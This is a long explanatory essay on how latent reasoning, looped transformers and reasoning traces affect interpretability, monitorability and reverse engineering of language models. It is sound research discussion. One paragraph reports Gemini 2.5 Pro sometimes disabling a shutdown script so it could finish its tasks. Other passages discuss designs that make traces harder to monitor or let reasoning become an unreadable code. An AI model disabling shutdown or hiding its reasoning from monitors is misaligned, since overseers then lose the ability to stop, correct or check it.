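Looped transformers can still write a trace, but they do more computation before each token by running the same layers more than once. In a September 2026 article, Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains them with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model. It runs through its 22 layers twice for each token, giving it the depth of 44 layers with the weights of 22. Ouro, a model from ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times.

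Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, pass on both a token and a vector. If h is the vector from the top layer and e is the embedding of the token just written, the next input is

input = (W·h) ⊙ σ(G·e)

W and G are learned matrices, σ turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The vector supplies the content, and the token controls how much of each entry gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation in a forward pass. Models with a billion parameters that used this method matched or approached ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. They also sometimes wrote shorter traces, though Raschka points out that this effect disappeared after the models learned to follow instructions.

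In the full-bandwidth design, the tokens still determine every vector in principle, so we could recompute the vectors by rerunning the model on the same text. But each top-layer vector depends on the one before it, so the rerun would have to process the text one position at a time. A chain of computation that isn't written in the tokens can therefore run the whole length of the text, which is impossible in an ordinary transformer.

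### How much deeper?

These designs increase opaque serial depth, the longest chain of operations that avoids readable text. Sheffield and colleagues multiply the depth of one pass by the number of loops or latent steps. For the 60-layer network with a depth of 5,160, this gives:

| Design | Calculation | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| One pass per token | 5,160 | 5,160 |
| All layers run twice per token | 2 × 5,160 | 10,320 |
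| 1,000 latent steps in a row | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

A chain of one million dependent operations needs at least 193 written tokens in the ordinary network. Two loops only halve that number, while 1,000 latent steps could let the network do the chain with no written tokens.

Looping can have a much larger effect if the loops share one store of keys and values. The first loop at a new token could then read what the last loop computed at an earlier token, so the depth of computation would grow with the length of the text.

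Wang and colleagues say their design increases serial depth by at most a constant factor when the model writes, because a chain through T tokens and L layers is proportional to T × L with or without the extra vector. Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless count the design as having very high opaque depth. These claims are compatible because the longest chain in a full-bandwidth model is about as long as in an ordinary model, but it can bypass the readable tokens that an ordinary model's chain passes through at every step.

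### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, also called looping, in GPT-6 Astra. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026) also reported that OpenAI had looped part of the network. Several safety researchers told Kahn or wrote publicly that they were alarmed, some of them less by Astra itself than by the chance that other companies would copy the technique and take it further.

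A looped transformer does its looping between one token and the next, so it can still write as many tokens as it could without looping, and Astra does write a trace. Kahn's article describes the final answer as the only readable output of a looped transformer, which is wrong as a general description.

OpenAI has not confirmed the design. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would fit a network that runs its layers twice, but as Raschka notes, it would also fit one with up to twice as many ordinary layers. Pachocki's statement rules out anything like 1,000 latent steps in a row.

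OpenAI reported that Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its trace than earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Nobody has established the cause. Sheffield and colleagues consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth being an important factor. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on the architecture. Raschka thinks Astra's traces are less informative mainly because they are shorter, since a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. Astra differs from earlier models in both training and design, so comparing them can't separate these explanations.

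### Decoding the latent steps

If a model reasons in vectors, researchers may still be able to translate them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), using Coconut and a similar method called CODI. CODI trains one model to answer both with a written trace and with latent vectors, and trains the activations just before the answer to be similar in both cases. They applied both methods to two small models, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, with six latent vectors per question.

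They first checked whether the models needed the latent vectors by cutting the latent phase short and making them answer. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no vectors as with all six. Models with written traces needed 47% to 98% of their steps to reach their final answer.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results cast doubt on a well-known claim about Coconut, that one latent vector can hold several possible next steps, which would let the model search many paths in parallel. Hao and colleagues drew this conclusion after Coconut solved 97.0% of one set of these puzzles, compared with 77.5% for a model with a written trace, and after they forced it to switch to text partway through. But when Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer immediately, after a written trace, or after latent vectors, the models did about as well on the puzzles answering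 immediately as they did using latent vectors. The gain therefore probably came from the training. The models might still search in parallel, perhaps while they read the question, but they don't need the latent vectors to do well.

On school arithmetic, the models did need some of their vectors. They solved these shares of the problems:

| Base model | Answer at once | Written trace | Coconut | CODI |
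|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 16.8% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.1% | 59.4% | 35.7% | 56.0% |

Dilgren and Wiegreffe read a vector by comparing it with the output vector of every token in the vocabulary and listing the ten closest matches. In one problem, the model must find the total time someone spends on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top matches for Coconut's latent vectors included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two products and their sum.

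They automated the search by working back from the answer. For each step of a known correct solution, they checked whether its result was among the ten matches for some vector, and whether the numbers it used appeared earlier. They found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of the problems that the models got right, and in 24% to 36% of those they got wrong. They found solutions borrowed from other problems only 2% to 8% of the time, so ten matches per vector are too few for an arbitrary solution to appear often.

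The highest figure, 93%, is for Coconut on GPT-2. For all these figures, the search could take numbers straight from the question. When it could not, it found complete solutions in only 8% to 17% of correct answers for the other three models, whose vectors generally hold the results of steps but not the numbers that went into them. The vectors also rarely show whether the model added or multiplied, so the search fills in the operation from the known solution.

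A second method works without a known solution. It takes the top whole number in each vector as the result of a step and lists the calculations that could have produced it. To test a candidate such as 3 × 10 = 30, it changes one of the numbers in the question. If the problem has four crosswords instead of three, the top number should change from 30 to 40. The method runs three such tests for each step.

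For Coconut on GPT-2, this method found a full chain of steps in 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one test, 84% with two tests, and 67% with all three. The rate for wrong answers was up to 62 percentage points lower. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps on these problems and is then more likely to miscalculate. A missing chain can therefore serve as a warning that the answer is wrong, but the explanation is also missing more often for wrong answers, where someone would want to use it to find the error.

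The tests show that a vector responds to the question as expected from the candidate step, but not that the model uses the vector to reach its answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that it does. They also warn that the vectors may be readable only because Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions. A model that learned latent reasoning from the start of its training might not represent its steps in this way.

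### When intermediate steps disappear

Longer chains of steps are harder to find. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model on a task where every intermediate result is known. The model receives a list of numbers, x₁, x₂ and so on, starts from s₁ = x₁, and repeats

s(t) = s(t−1) · x(t) + 1 (mod 50)

The results wrap around after 49. With three numbers, there is one intermediate result, s₂. It was readable in all six latent vectors, but the model didn't depend on all of them. Liang and Pan changed x₂ in the question, then copied in activations from the original run. Copying at the marker that starts the latent phase could restore the right answer every time. Copying at the first latent vector restored it about 80% of the time, and at the second about 70% of the time in the earlier layers. Copying at later vectors never restored it.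 As with "Texas" in the question about Dallas, a result can be readable in places where changing it has no effect.

Attention copied the last number directly from the question to the position where the model writes its answer, and the model combined it with s₂ there.

When a task had two intermediate results, the model represented both, but when it had three or more, researchers could read only the last one or two, even in tasks with 31 steps. Giving the model up to 20 latent vectors didn't make it represent more of the chain.

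When the modulus was a prime number such as 41, accuracy dropped sharply and even the last intermediate result was unreadable. Liang and Pan attribute this to how much information each step loses. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible results, so 1, 6 and 11 all become 10. About 59% of the multipliers from 1 to 49 lose information this way, and a model can often find the answer from a rough summary of the early steps and an exact account of the last few. Modulo a prime, only multiplying by zero loses information, so every early number still affects the answer. Liang and Pan found the same pattern when they replaced the arithmetic with lookup tables and directly controlled how many of the tables lost information.

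This task is artificial and the network is tiny, but the result shows that training a model on step-by-step solutions doesn't guarantee that its latent steps follow them. On long problems, we may be able to read only the end of the procedure.

### Readable states in DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma is a much larger model that also passes vectors between steps. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Each revision passes the current tokens and one vector per position to the next. Each vector is an average of the embeddings of all possible tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token at that position.

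*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) puts DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth at up to 608,016 if nobody can read the states between revisions. That is 28.6 times the 21,235 of the ordinary Gemma 4 model of the same size. In practice, DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would reduce its depth to about a third of that maximum. If people can read the states, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the ordinary model.

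To find out which figure is appropriate, they removed most of the information from the vectors. At each position, they kept the probabilities of the eight most likely tokens and made all the others equally unlikely. Performance on coding, mathematics and science tests didn't fall. It also held up when they kept only tokens with a probability above 3%. With that threshold, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled a word at the same position or nearby in the final text, even in the first revisions.

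Engels and colleagues distinguish variable transparency, which is being able to read the states, from algorithmic transparency, which is understanding how the model gets from one state to the next. Algorithmic transparency is harder here because every token in the block can change at once. They asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to state the answer before its reasoning. After four revisions, its answer was 9. It then filled in the reasoning below and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. Someone who read only the finished text would think the answer came first.

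In another case, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". The 3 is therefore visible in the earlier states but not in the finished text.

DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 on tests of how much a reader can learn from its output. Most of those outputs ran over many blocks, and the model writes the blocks in order, so the tests are weak evidence about reasoning within a single block. Reading every state would also be a lot of work, because 12 to 16 revisions of one block, with eight tokens for each of 256 positions, come to roughly 25,000 to 33,000 tokens.

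Sheffield and colleagues still count DiffusionGemma as having high opaque depth. They want a measure that developers can calculate before training, when nobody can yet test whether the vectors are readable, and they expect this kind of interpretation to work less well as models grow. Engels and colleagues agree that their result may not apply to other designs, because DiffusionGemma builds its vectors from token embeddings, which makes them unusually easy to translate back into tokens.

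### Translating vectors into sentences

Lists of likely tokens may not be enough to explain vectors that don't resemble words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models trained to translate between vectors and English. One, the verbaliser, receives a vector in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the vector from the description alone. The verbaliser gets a larger reward when the reconstructed vector is closer to the original.

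They score the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean vector)

As with R², a perfect score is 1. Their autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The researchers tested one description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and "habit" to "house" in the description, then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two vectors it produced to the model's activations. At a high enough strength, the model stopped ending its second line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked about half the time.

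The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king who isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

A good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a useful description, because the verbaliser can pass on information without explaining it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a version that reads 12 consecutive vectors. This version's descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, scored 0.64, while the full system scored about 0.8. Much of the score can therefore come from copied text. The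 study's other tests suggest this isn't yet a serious problem.

These experiments translated the activations of ordinary models. Engels and colleagues propose using the method on DiffusionGemma's vectors, which carry the reasoning from one step to the next.

### Does the explanation need text?

A two-level explanation can work even when the intermediate state is not text. For DiffusionGemma's vectors, a few likely tokens per position preserve the information the model uses from them, at least on average. In Coconut, researchers can often recover the unwritten steps of a sum.

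Passing text between steps doesn't guarantee that a reader can follow the reasoning either. Sheffield and colleagues describe a model that converts its vectors into long passages of English after each step, then converts them back. If the passages preserve the vectors almost perfectly, the model works just as it would if it passed on the vectors directly, and training could turn the words into an arbitrary code. Limiting how much information the model passes on doesn't guarantee readability either. Some researchers have trained models to reason in new tokens that each carry as few bits as a word but have no meaning in any human language.

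The explanation needs an intermediate state that people can decode and then check. The decoded version must contain everything the later steps use. Researchers can test this by discarding the rest of the state, as Engels and colleagues did. Changing the decoded content should also change the later steps as the explanation predicts. A narrow state makes both tests easier because it leaves less room for information that the decoding misses.

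Text still has a large advantage because readers already know the language, so the key, the part of the explanation that gives the meaning of the intermediate state, can be very short. For Coconut and DiffusionGemma, the key is mainly the model's own table of token vectors. For a natural language autoencoder, it is two more neural networks, which together are larger than the model they translate and have no short explanation themselves. Latent states that only such a translator can read could still be useful to an investigator, but they would make the full explanation longer.

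## Is complete reverse engineering easier or harder for reasoning models?

The answer depends on whether we compare a reasoning model with the same network made to answer immediately, or with a different network that answers immediately and does the task equally well.

### Same weights or equal ability?

With the same weights, a reasoning model can't be easier to explain in full. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about twice as many of Greenblatt's competition problems with a trace as without one, using the same step function both times. To explain the immediate answers, we need an account of that function on the problems alone. To explain the model with its traces as well, we need an account that also holds for every problem followed by part of a trace. An account that covers all these texts covers the bare problems too, so the shortest account of each kind must satisfy

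L(problems) ≤ L(problems and traces)

Complete reverse engineering has to cover every possible text, so for the same weights, the task is the same whether or not the model writes traces. The finished account would determine which traces the model can write, but someone would still have to work out the strategies in them, just as someone who knows the rules of chess still has to work out how to play well.

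But the trace makes Opus 4.5 much more capable, so it is fairer to hold ability constant. For example, GPT-6 Astra with filler tokens solved about as many of the same problems at once as Opus 4.5 solved with a trace. In terms of the sum for explanation length, a smaller network that writes traces is easier to explain than a larger one that answers at once if

step rules saved > choice rules + key + extra leftover

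The saving in step rules is the difference in length between the two networks' step rules. Nobody can yet measure these quantities for networks of this size, but small networks can solve many hard problems with a trace. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 84% of a set of problems from the AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition.

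The saving probably depends on the subject. A trace can replace a long calculation inside the network, but it can't supply a fact the network never learned. If a larger network's extra step rules mostly store facts, a smaller one might match it in mathematics but do much worse on factual questions.

### What the trace makes easier

The tokens so far determine everything an ordinary transformer computes next. Researchers can therefore start from any point in a trace and study the next step without reconstructing how the model got there. The network's depth also limits the computation they have to explain between two tokens.

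Checking each step separately can save an enormous amount of work. Zhang, Du and colleagues trained a network to track the arrangement of five objects, with 60 possible moves at each step. Each step has only 3,600 cases to check, and if the network gets them all right, it gets every sequence right, because each step starts from a correct result. A network that wrote only the final arrangement after 20 moves would have 60²⁰ possible inputs, a number with 36 digits.

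This argument works only if nothing else in the text affects the step. Something else in the text did affect it in Zhang and colleagues' network, which failed on sequences much longer than those in its training, although the 3,600 cases were the same. An explanation of a single step therefore has to show that the rest of the text makes no difference, and a long trace contains a lot of other text.

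A trace can also help researchers find the right explanation before they look inside the network. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a series of mathematics problems. Its traces suggested that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. They could explain this behaviour by reading the traces and changing the prompt once, but they learned nothing about the step rules this way.

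### What the trace makes harder

The 60-layer network from the discussion of depth can perform at most 5,160 sequential operations in one pass. Over a trace of 5,000 tokens, the longest chain can reach about 26 million operations. Each token can also depend on any earlier one, so about 12.5 million pairs of tokens might be linked.

Random sampling multiplies the number of traces to explain. Wang, Yu and colleagues found that a fifth of Qwen3-8B's tokens had an entropy close to or above that of a fair coin toss. At that rate, a 5,000-token trace contains at least as much randomness as 970 coin tosses, so the model could plausibly write about 2⁹⁷⁰ different traces for a single problem, a number with more than 290 digits. Nobody could go through them one by one, so an explanation has to describe what they have in common.

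Written tokens also block gradients, which many interpretability methods rely on. A gradient measures how much an output changes when an internal value changes slightly. Researchers can use gradients to trace an influence back through the layers within one forward pass, but not through the choice of a token. A slight change inside the network usually doesn't change which token is chosen and occasionally switches it to another, so the gradient through that choice is either zero or undefined. This is why an attribution graph like the one for 36 + 59 covers one token and treats the text before it as fixed. To trace an influence through a written token, researchers have to change the token and let the model continue, usually many times.

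Tracing the computation behind every token takes a lot of computing resources, even without following influences from one token to another. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for unfaithful traces by comparing the sentences that Llama 3.1 8B wrote with attribution graphs of the computation behind them. An earlier method that traces every token exceeded a processor's 80 gigabytes of memory on two of their four sets of questions.

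The paper's method traces only a few tokens per sentence. It first drops the tokens the model was most certain of. It scores each remaining token by replacing it with an alternative, letting the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measuring how much the sentence's meaning and the model's next predictions change. Tracing only the highest-scoring tokens reduced the number of traced tokens by 62% to 69% and peak memory by about half.

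The resulting detector agreed with human labels on 69% to 78% of traces, depending on the questions. A language model given only the text agreed on 53% to 74%. The graphs therefore seem to add information that is hard to get from the text. But the detector doesn't explain the traces, because it uses another neural network to condense each graph into a list of numbers. The method also leaves out two-thirds of the tokens, which a complete account couldn't do.

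### Errors over 5,000 tokens

Small errors in an explanation add up over a long trace. Suppose an explanation predicts each token correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent of one another. It then reproduces a trace of n tokens exactly with probability pⁿ:

| Accuracy per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
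| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

To reproduce half of all 5,000-token traces, an explanation can make only about one error per 7,200 tokens. If a model answers with a single token, an explanation with 99.9% accuracy per token gets about 99.9% of the answers right.

The assumption of independent errors makes a big difference. An explanation could be perfect on nine traces out of ten and get 1% of the tokens wrong in the tenth. Its average accuracy per token would also be 99.9%, but it would reproduce 90% of the traces exactly. To judge an explanation, we therefore need to know both its average accuracy and whether its errors are spread over all traces or concentrated in a few.

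Many errors are also harmless. If the explanation predicts "so" where the model writes "therefore", the answer will probably be the same. Let h be the chance that an error changes the answer. The chance that no error does so is then

(1 − (1 − p)·h)ⁿ

The experiments with planted errors give a rough estimate of h. Gemma-2-9B followed 3.9% of the errors in school word problems and 64.5% of the altered numbers and operations in multistep arithmetic. If we predict each of 5,000 tokens with 99.9% accuracy, the chance that prediction errors leave the answer unchanged is 82% at the first rate and 4% at the second. Most prediction errors are probably milder than a false number, so the true chances may be higher.

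However, this calculation assumes that something corrects the errors. In the experiments, Gemma corrected them itself as it continued the text. An explanation that has to run on its own can recover from its mistakes only if it includes the model's rules for noticing and fixing them. Its errors may also lead it to produce text that the model would never have written, and nobody has measured the explanation's accuracy on such text.

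For a model that samples its tokens, exact reproduction is too strict a test anyway. The model itself would write a different trace if we ran it again. A more sensible requirement is that the explanation should give each possible trace about the right probability. We can measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that Bogdan and colleagues used to compare distributions of answers. If the average divergence per token is δ on texts that the model writes, the divergence for whole traces of n tokens is nδ. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then limits how wrong the explanation can be about the probability of any outcome, such as a particular answer:

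difference in probability ≤ √(nδ/2)

δ must be at most 0.000001 to guarantee that no answer's probability is off by more than five percentage points after 5,000 tokens. This standard is very demanding, but it covers the worst case. Many different traces lead to the same answer, so an explanation with a much larger δ could still predict the answers well.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

A stricter way to test an explanation is to use it in a mathematical proof about the model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each proof gives a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. A good explanation should allow a proof that is both short (it takes little computation) and tight (the guaranteed minimum is close to the true accuracy). *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the approach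 for grading the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer with one attention head and no feed-forward component. Their one-sentence explanation of the mechanism is that the head attends far more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it.

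The simplest proof ignores this explanation and runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. A shorter one uses the network's structure to show that it needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network gets the relevant simple inputs right, it must also get the more complicated ones right. Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation, for example by treating all sufficiently small numbers alike. These are the average results for four of the 102 types of proof:

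| What the proof does | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Checks inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treats small numbers alike | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also uses a cheaper estimate of the errors in attention | About 2 million | 31.6% |

The explanation makes the proof millions of times shorter but the guarantee much weaker. The networks are right 99.9% of the time, but the shorter proofs can't establish this because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights. A proof has to cover the worst case, in which these irregularities reduce accuracy as much as possible.

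These worst-case errors grow when a computation has several parts. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and a simple approximation of the product has only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel instead of growing from layer to layer.

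A reasoning model chains thousands of forward passes together, so small errors in an explanation of each pass could build up. Written tokens may prevent some of this, because choosing a token works like rounding. Suppose the model gives "7" a probability of 0.95 and the explanation predicts 0.93. If both take the most likely token, both write "7", and the next pass starts from identical text, without the error. If the model passed on a vector instead, the error could carry over to the next step. Rounding doesn't help when two tokens are almost equally likely, because a small error can then change which one the explanation predicts.

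This suggests that a proof about a reasoning model could have two parts, one that bounds the error of each step and one that follows the procedure from token to token. Such a proof would go far beyond the networks that Gross and colleagues studied. They used inputs of four numbers because those were the longest they could check completely, and they could not do much to shorten the part of the proof that covers copying.

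### Giving one model's trace to another

If the text of a trace contains the procedure, another model should be able to use it. Cheng and colleagues tested this by giving traces from three stronger reasoning models to four weaker ones. With a complete trace, the weaker models almost matched the stronger ones. The average gap was 0.2 percentage points on AIME problems, 0.5 on MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions, and 3.6 on ZebraLogic's logic puzzles.

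This could simply mean the weaker models copied the answer from the trace. To find out, Cheng and colleagues divided each trace into ten parts and gave the weaker models the first part, then the first two, and so on. The weaker models had to answer immediately in one version of the test and could continue reasoning first in the other.

When the weaker models had to answer AIME problems immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the trace had stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88% came before the trace stated it. An unfinished trace can therefore help another model reach the answer, but that model has to do the remaining reasoning itself and might do it differently from the first model.

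Cheng and colleagues also examined 494 cases where a weaker model couldn't solve the problem alone but could with part of the trace, before the trace gave the answer. In about half, the useful text described an approach, such as an equation or a way to divide the problem into cases. In most of the others, it gave intermediate results. A language model classified the useful text, and people agreed with it on 42 of the 50 cases they checked.

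The results for the other questions were less clear. On MMLU-Pro, 64% of the first correct immediate answers came before the trace stated the answer, probably because the weaker models already knew some of the material. On ZebraLogic, where an answer has many parts, the trace had stated an average of 83% of the parts by the time the weaker models first answered correctly without further reasoning, compared with 38% when they could reason further.

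Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) used a stricter version of the test in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* They had another model delete any stated answers from the traces before passing the traces on, then checked how often five reasoning models gave the same answer, right or wrong. On problems that involve calculating a medical value from a patient's notes, agreement rose from 25% without a trace to 66% with a shared one.

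The models often agreed on wrong answers, which is good evidence that they were following the text. For example, gpt-oss-20b solved 45% of these problems with no trace but only 24% with traces from a weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training with rewards also seems to make traces easier for other models to follow. After Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained this way on these problems, its traces produced 46% agreement among the five models, up from 25%.

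Transfer shows whether a trace helps another reader, but not how the original model used it. A model might reach its answer early and then write a clear argument that leads any reader to the same answer. Or a trace could be essential to the model that wrote it but useless to others because it relies on private conventions. *CoT-X* (2025) found that traces transfer better within a model family than between families, so some of what a reader needs to use a trace may be specific to the family. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) suggests that only more capable readers can use very compressed traces. If traces get shorter as models improve, humans could also have trouble using them.

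### One pass, one task or the whole model

If every forward pass is a bag of heuristics, an explanation in terms of heuristics can have one of three scopes. The narrowest lists the heuristics that produced one token in a single pass. A broader one lists all the heuristics the model uses for one kind of problem. The broadest would be complete reverse engineering, which covers every heuristic in the model and every way they combine.

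A trace helps most in explaining how a model does one kind of task. It can divide the work into recurring steps, so the same few heuristics might explain many tokens. For example, Cabannes and colleagues found an iteration head, in which one fetching circuit served every step of several tasks. A trace does little to simplify a single pass, and a long answer requires thousands of passes. By the argument about equal weights, it also doesn't shorten an account of the whole model.

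A collection of such accounts might never explain the whole model. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asks whether each small region of the possible inputs could have a mechanistic explanation without any single explanation covering them all. We would then still have to explain how the model identifies which kind of problem it is given, and what it does with problems that fit no known kind.

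One objection to the whole approach is that simple heuristics don't guarantee a simple model, just as a computer with billions of logic gates can be hard to understand even though each gate is easy to understand. Almost any computation breaks down into simple pieces if there can be enough of them. The claim that a model is a bag of heuristics therefore predicts very little unless it limits how the pieces combine, for example by requiring that each heuristic depend directly on no more than five others.

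Defenders of the approach reply that people may not need to keep many heuristics in mind at once, and that software can help label them. A faithful trace strengthens this reply because it shows intermediate results, as a program does when it prints its variables. But the objection still applies to the choices between steps. The 2,027 rules that Gemini followed were each simple, but together they could run any program.

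### Is a complete account the right goal?

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind think interpretability researchers should mostly pursue goals other than complete reverse engineering. They argue that the field's practical successes came from very incomplete understanding, and that near-complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people may be able to interpret. Their versions reproduced the activations more and more accurately, but they learned little from this about whether the features were useful. They now recommend choosing a concrete task that shows whether understanding has improved, and trying simple methods first, including reading the trace.

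They don't rule out that more ambitious work could succeed, and they don't want it to stop. They also think researchers can contribute more by working on reasoning models than on sparse autoencoders, because fewer people have studied reasoning models. A commenter objects that people rarely know in advance what a major discovery will be good for, so researchers who insist on a clear path to usefulness may miss the most important discoveries.

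In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that people need a different kind of explanation, one that shows what an AI system takes to be true and what it is trying to achieve. Knowing that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active isn't enough, since the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a running record of a system's goals, judgements and degrees of confidence. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, and the goal of making that move.

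Even this log couldn't be complete. A system that believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every statement Q, so the list of its beliefs would be infinite. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only the active or most important attitudes. A trace resembles such a log because it consists of sentences and sometimes includes goals and probabilities. Chalmers calls it "pre-interpreted" but warns that traces are often unfaithful and probably omit important attitudes.

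Chalmers accepts that one system can have several good explanations. An explanation in terms of the algorithm will often predict behaviour better, while one in terms of goals and beliefs may be easier to understand and give the reasons for an action. On this view, someone could have a complete description of the step function and still not know why a model chose a plan. They might learn that from a checked trace, even though the trace doesn't explain how the network computes each token.

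Leo Gao of OpenAI still wants to reverse engineer models completely. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares partial methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects deeper understanding to remain useful when future systems differ from current ones.

The main evidence of progress is that circuits have become simpler. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the feed-forward components. Gao's team can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also use a harder test, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training data instead of the data for one task. A person can often fully understand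 one of these circuits in a day.

These circuits come from new networks that Gao's team trained to have few connections, so they don't explain existing models. Parts of these networks outside the chosen circuits are also much harder to interpret. Gao next wants to build a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. Researchers might then learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

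A commenter replies that people can't fully understand a capable model, because it learns more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Letting people look up the details for one question at a time might help, but networks often compensate when researchers remove a component, which makes it hard to be sure of any answer.

If a small network with few connections can do more by writing a trace, researchers could study fairly capable reasoning without explaining a very large network. They would still need to explain how the small network chooses its next step, and it is an open question whether its circuits stay simple after training on long traces.
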